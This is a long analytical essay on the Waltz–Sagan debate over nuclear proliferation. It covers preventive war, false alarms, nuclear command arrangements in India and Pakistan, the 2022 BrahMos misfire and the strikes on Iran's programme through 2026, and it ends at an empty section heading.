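The idea of preventive war returned under Eisenhower. In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could "guarantee" success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of weapons. Eisenhower had already objected to the idea that June, when he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government.

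Civilian leaders won the argument against preventive war each time, and Sagan does not say that the United States nearly attacked. Some other civilians had also called for it, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann. Eisenhower had been a career soldier, but as president he had to think about who would govern the devastated territory afterward. This suggests that officers' narrow responsibilities do more than a military temperament to explain their support for preventive war.

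Waltz replied that officers are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, tested the common belief that soldiers are more cautious than civilians and found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states. American officers may therefore be cautious partly because civilians supervise them. But the study compares kinds of government, and countries under military rule may also have more dangerous neighbours.

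### Forces that are easier to destroy than they look

Commanders may leave their weapons exposed to attack because they would rather spend money on more missiles or aircraft than on shelters and mobile launchers. Such protection often requires new units that the existing branches resist. Officers who expect to strike first see little need to protect their weapons. Organizations also tend to correct weaknesses only after a failure, which in this case could be a successful enemy strike.

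Sagan found this pattern in the American missile programme. As late as 1956 General Curtis LeMay, a strong supporter of bombers, ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the air force's weapons, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The air force funded it properly only after civilian officials threatened to set up a separate agency.

Soviet military routines revealed weapons that were supposed to be secret. Crews building missile sites in Cuba in 1962 arranged the air-defence batteries in the same star-shaped pattern they used at home, and American analysts recognized it. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages through an undersea cable to a missile submarine base, and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable. The US Navy could then keep an attack submarine behind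 each Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific.

These cases weaken Waltz's argument that about ten hidden warheads would be enough, because an attacker who learns how one is hidden may then know how all ten are hidden. If the warheads all survive or are all destroyed together, the chance of any surviving in the earlier example falls from 9.6 per cent to 1 per cent, which is no higher than the threshold for deterrence.

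China's record gives some support to both Sagan and Waltz. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike capability until the early 1980s. Sagan blames this partly on technical problems and political turmoil, but also on missile commanders who asked for larger arsenals and did little to protect the missiles they had. Waltz was too hopeful about how quickly a state would protect its weapons. But nobody attacked China in those years, although Soviet forces practised an attack in 1969, so even a vulnerable arsenal may have been enough to deter one.

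### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers who study dangerous technology disagree about whether good management can prevent serious accidents. High reliability theorists studied organizations with good safety records, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, and thought others could copy their methods. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists these methods as back-up systems, constant training, a strong safety culture, learning from past accidents, and giving authority to the people closest to a problem.

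Normal accident theory is more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argued that complexity and tight coupling make a major accident almost inevitable in some systems, whatever precautions people take. The parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that people have little time to catch a mistake. A large nuclear force on high alert has both features, because thousands of people and machines must be able to launch it within minutes.

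The two theories differ most clearly over back-up systems. Suppose a warning system is wrong in 1 case out of 100. If a second, independent system has to agree with it, both will be wrong in only 1 case out of 10,000. But suppose that in 1 case out of 1,000 a single fault misleads both. The probability of a joint error is then about

0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011,

which is eleven times higher. Adding more systems with the same weakness would never bring it below 0.001.

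A back-up can even cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent. In the late 1950s the United States began building radars at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles. If the radars went silent, commanders would not know whether the equipment had failed or a bomb had hit it. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) therefore installed bomb detectors at the base, and SAC also kept a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons circling above to watch the base. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had exploded, the detectors would have appeared to confirm a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had thought of this. A B-52 did crash near the base in January 1968, though without a nuclear explosion.

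Sagan added organizational politics to Perrow's theory. Firing an operator is cheaper than changing a bad procedure, and it protects senior people from blame. Operators know this, so they have good reason to keep quiet about mistakes. The loyalty that high reliability theorists admire can also lead people to cover up mistakes.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argued in *Organization Studies* that the two schools had talked past each other by failing to distinguish reliability from safety. A missile that always launches on command is reliable, for example, but that doesn't make it safer if the command was a mistake.

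### What Sagan found in American nuclear operations

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against American records, especially those from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. The alarm at an air base in Wisconsin then wrongly signalled that war might have begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft before an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Soon afterwards an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

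Other dangers came from the forces' own preparations. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled. Nobody had considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside approval. Someone later altered the evidence, and higher authorities did not find out. On 28 October, a radar operator ran a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba. NORAD received a report that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida, and learned it was false only when nothing exploded.

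Sagan found that the forces learned very little from these incidents. American commands repeated some of the same dangerous practices during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973.

This record is a hard test of whether professional forces under civilian control behave safely, but a much easier one for normal accident theory, because the United States had thousands of warheads, bombers in the air and missiles ready to launch. A country with ten warheads in storage may have less money and experience, but much less can go wrong. Sagan partly accepted this. He advised Russia and the United States to become more like those new nuclear states that kept weapon parts away from missiles and aircraft, but he expected those states' safety problems to grow quickly once they deployed assembled weapons.

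### Do near misses show danger or good safeguards?

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into one of them. Radar stations detected no missiles, and relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces the alarm to routine testing of an overloaded computer system.

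Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, counts several false warnings of all-out attack in the period up to June 1980. In the June incidents, screens showed up to roughly 2,000 missiles, and different command centres saw different numbers. According to a declassified briefing published by the National Security Archive, the cause was a faulty chip. Strategic Air Command changed its procedures to wait for NORAD to report its confidence in a warning before readying its forces.

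Some B-52 crews had started their engines, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in a memo to President Carter, which Time magazine later described, that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said of the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that people had become complacent about them.

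Researchers still disagree in much the same way. Chatham House argued in 2014 that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying the rules. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) replied that the people in charge had nearly always been prudent and that the incidents were not as close to disaster as they sound.

These false alarms are better evidence that people hesitate to start a nuclear war than that the warning systems were sound. A safeguard worked in 1979, when officers checked the warning against radar data that did not come from the faulty source. After the shooting in Duluth, an official at the Wisconsin air base had to improvise, ending the alarm by driving onto the runway. In the Tampa case no safeguard exposed the error before the supposed missile was due to land, but nobody launched anything in response, even at the height of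 the crisis.

Counting the alarms does not show how dangerous each one was. If there had been ten serious alarms, each with a 7 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all ten without one would be 0.93¹⁰, or about 48 per cent. A peaceful record is therefore unsurprising even if each alarm was very dangerous, and it is also the expected result if the risk was tiny.

### What Waltz and Sagan disagree about

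Waltz replied that the older nuclear states had kept control of their weapons when the weapons were crude and relations were at their worst. He saw no reason why new nuclear states should find it harder, especially with fewer weapons to guard. In an earlier book, he had also written that his general theory did not need every state to be rational, because states that did badly would "fall by the wayside" and others would copy the successful ones. Sagan answered that a nuclear state's falling by the wayside would mean that it used its weapons.

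Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, thought Waltz's and Sagan's positions were more compatible than they seemed. Both accept the three requirements, and neither expects leaders to seek a nuclear war. They disagree about how easily organizations can thwart leaders' intentions. Sagan predicts that deterrence will fail at some point, but not in every crisis. Knopf therefore suggested that Waltz's theory explains what usually happens and Sagan's explains some of the exceptions.

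By the usual standards of social science, Waltz's theory has the better record, because no two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war. Knopf thought this was a poor basis for policy. He quoted Peter Feaver's remark that a theory of deterrence that was right 99.5 per cent of the time would be a triumph for social science, but would still be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. If each crisis had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war in 200 crises would be about 63 per cent. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is a good reason for caution, but it also makes Sagan's prediction almost impossible to disprove, because deterrence could still fail later however long the peace lasts.

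Knopf also argued that a nuclear war could begin without any organizational failure. Waltz thought a first strike would be pointless if it cost the attacker half a dozen cities. Knopf replied that a leader who expected an enemy attack might see a choice between losing six cities and losing twelve. If the leader puts the probability of that attack at *r*, waiting costs an average of 12 × *r* cities, while striking first costs 6. Striking first then looks better if

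*r* > 6 / 12 = 50 per cent.

A false warning could push *r* above that level, so an organization's mistake could lead a rational leader to start a war.

The same fear may explain why the superpowers built such large arsenals. Waltz blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking", and Sagan replied that muddled thinking could just as easily produce forces that were too weak. Knopf's explanation was that leaders who think deterrence might fail have a reason to buy weapons that could destroy some of the enemy's before they are used. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews four newer books on why nuclear states, particularly the United States, have kept competing when theories like Waltz's suggest they could stop.

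Knopf agreed with Feaver that no command system can remove every risk. If only the leader can order a launch, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the leader. Giving more commanders the power to launch makes such an attack less tempting, but it also raises the chance that one of them will launch without orders.

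## How well do newer nuclear states control their weapons?

Feaver calls this conflict the always/never dilemma. Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to work when they order a launch and never to work without that order. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital will stop a rogue officer from launching, but it will also stop a loyal officer from retaliating if an enemy has destroyed the capital.

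The dilemma is hardest for a state with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed neighbour. Missiles can travel between India and Pakistan within minutes. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, Christopher Clary doubts that either government would have time to detect an attack, reach a decision and fire back before the missiles landed. A single strike might also kill everyone authorised to order retaliation. Because of such weaknesses, *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) disputes the common view that a second-strike capability is easy to get.

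One remedy is pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to launch without a fresh order from the leader. Saddam Hussein appears to have done this with Iraq's chemical weapons, in case an attack wiped out the regime.

Suppose an enemy has an 80 per cent chance of killing a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. The probability of retaliation is then about 20 per cent. If the leaders give 20 commanders the means to launch, retaliation becomes almost certain. But if each commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without good reason during a crisis, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

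1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 per cent.

In the earlier example based on Waltz's reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, so a government that shared his view would not need to take the risk of pre-delegating launch authority. Governments that pre-delegate either want a much higher chance of retaliation than he thought necessary or want their weapons to do something harder than deter a nuclear attack, such as stop an invading army.

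### When commanders become able to launch

Older studies, based mostly on American experience, divided nuclear states into those whose leaders kept control of the weapons and those whose leaders handed it to commanders. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, objected that every state has to hand over control eventually, because somebody in uniform must fire the weapon, and that states differ in when they do it. Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver used the same idea to classify every nuclear state except Russia and the United States by when commanders become physically able to launch, with or without permission.

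| Arrangement | When commanders become able to launch | States | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Britain, and France at least during the Cold War | An officer could launch without orders on any day |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Pakistan, and probably North Korea | Leaders loosen control just as tension rises |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | China, India, Israel, and South Africa before it disarmed | An attack could kill the leaders before they order retaliation |

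Britain has one of the loosest arrangements. Its missile submarines carry everything a crew needs to fire, and no electronic lock requires a code from London. Each prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders what to do if they lose contact with the government, and the letter stays in a safe on board. South Africa, which had one of the tightest arrangements, kept the two halves of each bomb in separate vaults, and the president had to send orders through two ministers before anyone could join the halves.

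Arceneaux and Feaver then asked why states choose one arrangement over another. Fear of nuclear attack explained little, since China and India both had nuclear-armed enemies and kept tight control anyway. Fear of invasion by a stronger conventional army explained more. France during the Cold War, Pakistan and North Korea all had this fear and adopted delegative or conditional arrangements. A government in that position wants its enemy to believe that even a limited war could turn nuclear. States that plan to use nuclear weapons first also tend to have looser control. Britain is an exception, since it plans to use its weapons late but still gives its crews the means to fire.

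Domestic politics matters too. Armed forces with a say in nuclear policy tend to get custody of the weapons, and British forces successfully resisted having locks put on theirs. During unrest, leaders tighten control to keep domestic rivals from getting a bomb, as China's did during the Cultural Revolution and South Africa's did under apartheid. Established practices also persist, which may be why British and French arrangements changed so little after the Soviet Union collapsed.

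Each of these explanations fails in at least one country. With only eight countries to compare, most of them secretive, it is hard to tell how much each factor matters. Pakistan, for example, has reasons to delegate early because of its weaker army and plans for first use, but fear of unrest gives it a reason not to. Arceneaux and Feaver interpret its conditional arrangement as a compromise.

### How India and Pakistan keep their warheads

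Indian politicians kept the armed forces out of nuclear decisions. A 1999 draft doctrine gave the prime minister control over nuclear use, and India's nuclear forces have a separate chain of command from its conventional ones. Until at least the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores of the bombs and a defence research agency held the triggers and detonators. An officer who wanted to use a bomb without permission would have needed help from both. India's weapons probably also have locks that need a centrally held code shortly before launch.

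In Pakistan the prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which oversees the arsenal, but the military-led Strategic Plans Division has the real power over it. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of the country's National Defence Complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan stores the three or four parts of each warhead in separate places and assembles them only at "the eleventh hour". Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) repeat this account in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, but they have less confidence in their estimates for Pakistan than in those for most other nuclear states because the Pakistani government publishes so little.

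Storing a nuclear weapon's parts in separate places is probably the best protection against unauthorized use in peacetime, because one thief or disloyal officer can't fire it. It also makes an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely. But it creates more sites and shipments to guard, and it stops helping once soldiers put the parts together.

Early in a crisis, Pakistan's soldiers would probably begin assembling warheads, fitting them to missiles and moving them out of their bases, and field commanders might receive the power to authorize use of the weapons. Arceneaux and Feaver warn that India might notice the movements, mistake them for preparations to attack and strike first. They also warn that Pakistan's leaders might be trying to calm the crisis while its armed forces prepared for nuclear war, and that both governments would be judging the situation with poor information.

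Pakistan's weapons have locks too, but they are probably simple ones that technical teams at the bases can bypass. Such locks protect better against thieves than against the people guarding the weapons. Pakistan therefore also relies on a personnel reliability programme, which screens people who work with its weapons. Screening makes it less likely that an extremist will get such a job, but cannot rule it out. In India, two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984.

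American officials became more worried about Pakistan's security after it developed short-range nuclear weapons such as the Nasr, a missile meant to stop an Indian invasion. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who used to oversee the arsenal, said in 2015 that Pakistan feared an attack by eight or nine Indian brigades within two to four days, and that weapons like the Nasr had made such an attack impractical. A short-range missile has to be fairly close to the fighting, where its crew might lose contact with headquarters or be overrun. This gives Pakistan a strong reason to let crews fire early, though it does not seem to do so in peacetime. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* lists the Nasr as operational but places Pakistan's warheads in central storage.

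Many of Pakistan's missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an enemy that sees one coming cannot tell which kind it is carrying. Pakistan has set up an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, said in The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) that Pakistan had recognized the ambiguity as a mistake. The new command could also reduce the risk of unauthorized nuclear use if it keeps nuclear-capable launchers away from units that expect to fire in a conventional war.

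### Submarines and sealed missiles

India is moving away from storing warheads separately from missiles, at least for part of its arsenal. Some of its newer missiles come in sealed canisters that keep them ready to fire, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported that India appeared to be fitting warheads to some of them in advance. The Stimson Center's online magazine, *South Asian Voices*, estimated in July 2026 that canisters cut launch time from hours to minutes. The dozen Indian warheads that Kristensen and Korda count as deployed would be on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols.

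CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, replied that limited patrols are a technical requirement of having nuclear-armed submarines, and that most Indian warheads remain in central storage. This is probably true, but a submarine on a nuclear patrol has to carry its warheads, so the old division of the parts between two organizations cannot protect them at sea. Only the locks and the discipline of the crew can prevent an unauthorized launch. The same is true of a canister on land if the warhead is already inside.

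An article in South Asian Voices proposed a new category for India and China, in which political leaders keep tight control of most weapons but a few units can launch if an attack kills those leaders. The article argued that the threat of retaliation is credible only if a submarine crew has some authority or physical ability to launch. This does not quite follow, because a surviving successor on land could send the crew an order and a code. India has said it wants alternate chains of command for this purpose. Unlike British submarines, India's would then depend on the radio link surviving.

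Pakistan is still testing its sea-based weapons. If India and China keep more warheads ready to fire, Pakistan may feel pressure to assemble some of its own in peacetime.

### The missile India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force crew accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed jointly with Russia, into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and, according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022), did not hit civilians or a military target. Pakistan's armed forces announced the intrusion the next day. In its first statement, on 11 March, India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022).

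Pakistan did not fire back. It complained to the United Nations and asked for a joint investigation, but India conducted its own. In August the Indian air force announced that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal 2022). The defence ministry had earlier blamed a malfunction.

More details came out because one of the officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) reports that the inquiry heard 16 witnesses and found that the missile's "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, quotes a finding that the convoy's commander should have made sure the crew disconnected all the missiles before the launcher moved. The air force told the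 court that the crew knew about the connection and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

Sharma replied that an engineering officer had no specific duty to connect or disconnect the missiles. According to Kazmi, Sharma also accused two other officers of overriding on-screen safety warnings, including a conspicuous red one about firing a live weapon. The two sides disagree about who was responsible, but both describe people ignoring existing safeguards.

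The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023) reports that the government's lawyer told the court the launch could have led to war. The lawyer was defending the dismissals and had a reason to stress the danger. Pakistan's restraint is encouraging, but this was one missile in peacetime. Pakistani commanders might have reacted differently if it had hit an air base during a crisis.

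The missile was not under India's nuclear command, so the accident is only indirect evidence about how India guards its nuclear weapons. It shows that a crew could fire at a nuclear-armed neighbour without an order, even in a country whose leaders keep tight control over nuclear use. The same mistake with a nuclear-capable missile would not cause a nuclear explosion if the warhead was in storage, but if the warhead was already attached, the code lock might be the only remaining safeguard.

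### Are small arsenals easier to control?

Political scientists debated in the 1990s how well newer nuclear states could control their weapons. Jordan Seng, in *Less Is More* (1997), thought minor nuclear states had some advantages over the superpowers. A leader with a few weapons needs only a few people to look after them and can choose those people carefully. Such a state can also hide its weapons instead of keeping them ready to launch, so it has less need to give commanders launch authority in advance. David Karl, in *Proliferation Pessimism and Emerging Nuclear Powers* (1996–97), argued that pessimists had relied too heavily on the American and Soviet experience, and that normal accident theory fit new arsenals poorly because they were small and simple.

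Feaver answered the optimists in *Neooptimists and the Enduring Problem of Nuclear Proliferation* (1997). A small arsenal is easier to destroy, so its owner has a reason to keep the weapons ready and let commanders fire them quickly. Many new nuclear states also have less money for safeguards and less stable governments.

The difference in arsenal size supports Seng's view to some extent. The United States has about 22 times as many usable warheads as Pakistan, so if every warhead carried the same small risk of an accident, the American arsenal would be about 22 times as dangerous. Pakistan would lose this advantage only if each of its warheads was about 22 times as risky as an American one. That seems unlikely while the warheads are in pieces, but it is easier to imagine when soldiers are assembling them in a hurry and driving them to unfamiliar places.

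However, the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to how tightly leaders control it. China has far more warheads than Britain but has historically kept much tighter control. North Korea has fewer warheads than Israel but probably plans to hand over control sooner. The threat of invasion and the influence of the armed forces seem to matter more.

Seng and Karl were right that new nuclear states could manage their weapons without copying the superpowers. India and Pakistan kept their warheads apart from their missiles for years, and none of the eight countries that Arceneaux and Feaver studied has had an accidental or unauthorized nuclear launch. But Feaver was right about the pressures on these states. Pakistan plans to give up much of its central control early in a crisis, and India seems to be keeping some weapons ready in peacetime. According to Clary, many nuclear states kept their weapons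 disassembled at first but later accepted less safety in exchange for readiness.

Feaver's later chapter with Arceneaux accepts part of the optimists' case and concludes that both camps have "something about which to be modest". The good safety record mostly covers years when Indian and Pakistani warheads were in storage, so it is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis, with assembled weapons on the road and field commanders able to fire them.

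## Are states attacked before they finish the bomb?

No enemy bombed India's or Pakistan's nuclear facilities while they were building their first weapons, although Indian officials considered attacking the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s. Nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran were bombed. A state that is building a bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack but can't yet threaten them with nuclear retaliation. This problem arises each time a new state tries to build a bomb, however well deterrence might work once it has one.

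### How long a state stays exposed

A state seeking nuclear weapons has to produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium, turn it into working warheads, fit these to missiles or aircraft, and train units to use them. Enemies may try to stop it at any of these stages with sanctions, sabotage, assassination or air strikes, and Dalton points out that they may start before its leaders have decided to build a bomb.

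If a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is enough to deter an attacker, as in the earlier example, the danger passes early, once rivals can't rule out a hidden bomb. But a government may value stopping an enemy from ever getting the bomb far more than an ordinary conquest. If it puts the gain at 200 instead of 10, the chance of retaliation has to exceed

200 / 1,000 = 20 per cent,

which one or two crude bombs might not provide, so the state would stay exposed for longer.

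Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Most of the targets had no bomb, so these findings don't contradict Waltz's argument about nuclear retaliation, but they do suggest that conventional forces are poor protection for a state that is still building a bomb.

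The risk of at least one attack also rises with each new nuclear state. If a programme is exposed for eight years, with a 5 per cent chance of attack in each, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. With three such programmes, it is about 71 per cent. The slow spread that Waltz wanted would put more time between these dangerous periods without making them any safer.

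### Five attacks and their effects

States have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Some of these attacks were part of wars that had begun for other reasons. Iraq, for instance, repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station in the 1980s. In the five cases below, stopping a weapons programme was a main reason for the attack.

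| Attack | Stated aim | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Stop Iraq from making bombs with the Osirak reactor | Destroyed the reactor before it started up, but Iraq then expanded a secret enrichment programme |
| US-led invasion of Iraq, March 2003 | Rid Iraq of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | None, because Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 |
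| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Remove a reactor that Israel believed was for weapons | Destroyed the reactor, and Syria is not known to have built another |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Stop Iran from getting a bomb | Wrecked the main enrichment plants, but most of the highly enriched uranium probably survived |
| United States and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | Stop Iran from getting a bomb, among other aims | Did more damage to nuclear sites, but left the uranium unaccounted for |

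The Osirak raid is the hardest to judge. It closed off one route to a bomb, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into another, uranium enrichment. Inspectors learned the scale of this effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. Waltz had expected the raid to make Arab governments more determined and more secretive, and in Iraq it did. But Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and without the raid it might have had both a reactor and enrichment plants.

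Israel's raid on Syria's reactor is the best case for bombing. Syria had built the reactor with North Korean help and had no obvious second route to a weapon. Israel didn't publicly admit to the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. But civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so nobody can tell how long the raid alone would have kept the country from getting a weapon.

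In 2003 the United States went to war over a nuclear programme that no longer existed. Dalton blames flawed intelligence and catastrophic decision-making. Saddam had also increased suspicion by obstructing inspectors for years. The transition problem can therefore affect states that are only suspected of arming.

### What is left of Iran's programme

Israel began the twelve-day campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft and missiles hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) believes the attacks affected seven facilities that had held nuclear material, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). A think tank estimated that nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, stopped working, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

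The uranium that Iran had already enriched is a bigger worry. The IAEA estimates that when the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, meaning that about 60 per cent of it was uranium-235, the form used in bombs. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent. To get 1 kg of uranium-235, a state needs about 140 kg of natural uranium, 1.7 kg of the 60 per cent material or 1.1 kg of the 90 per cent material usual in weapons. Iran had therefore done nearly all the work, and a small hidden plant might be able to finish it. The stock contains about

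0.6 × 440.9 ≈ 265 kg

of uranium-235. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg, so this is enough for about ten.

On the eve of the 2026 war, the IAEA and Western governments believed most of this material was intact, and diplomats said much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan (Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). Satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly visiting the tunnel entrance. Iran had also told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran could also rebuild in a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, which the Institute for Science and International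 Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes as a candidate site for anything from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium.

The strikes greatly reduced what Iran could produce, but they also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of what it had. Before the 2025 war, inspectors had checked 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg stock. A year later the IAEA could not say how large the stock was, where it was or whether Iran was enriching more. Some of this ignorance predates the strikes, because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

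The second war began on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. The IAEA's list of damage to nuclear sites is fairly short. Satellite pictures showed damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant, severe damage to a heavy-water factory, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Shafaq News reported in June that the agency's overall assessment of the programme had hardly changed after three months of war.

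### The talks since June 2026

The two governments agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum on 17 June. In the text Iran Watch published as *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), Iran repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed not to change its programme during the talks. Both sides agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum. They left future enrichment to a final deal, which they gave themselves sixty days to reach.

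Fighting resumed within two weeks of the announcement. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept meeting but remained far apart. Trump suggested he would accept a fifteen-year halt to enrichment, but Iran wanted a shorter one. He also seemed to want the diluted uranium sent abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. The sixty days ran out on 17 August without a deal.

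Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss wider inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran has reason to fear that inspection reports would help its enemies choose targets, but those enemies have reason to suspect whatever they can't inspect, so an agreement is very hard to reach.

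On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had been involved in the talks, to concentrate on domestic matters. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said that talks could resume on the basis of the June memorandum if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, was still largely closed, and the American navy was blockading Iranian ports.

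The war has also hurt the side that started it. Vance blamed it for the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Trump admitted the war had raised prices but said he would "do it again". This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that governments will accept serious harm to their own interests to stop a programme they fear.

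### Attacks that governments decided against

Governments have also planned or discussed several attacks that they never carried out. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked American attack on Chinese nuclear sites. They were willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviets showed no interest.

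Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. In August 1969, a few months after the border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb, but its nuclear force was still small and vulnerable. The Soviet Union never attacked the facilities, and it opened border talks with China in October.

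Soviet leaders may have held back because they could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, as Waltz's theory would suggest. But they also had to consider a long land war against a huge army, and the United States had made its disapproval known. They may also have been bluffing to get China to negotiate. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that autumn and put their forces on alert, which made an accident or a misjudgement more likely.

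In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea. The North Koreans were removing fuel from their reactor at Yongbyon, and the fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The defense secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy the site from the air. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders expected a full war to cause hundreds of thousands of military casualties in its first three months. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped start talks, which led to a freeze on the reactor that October. The freeze lasted about eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

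American intelligence thought North Korea might already have one or two bombs in 1994, but planners seem to have worried more about the threat to Seoul. North Korea was unusual in having an enemy's capital within artillery range. Iran had missiles and could close the Strait of Hormuz, but it was still attacked twice.

### Does the record favour Waltz or Sagan?

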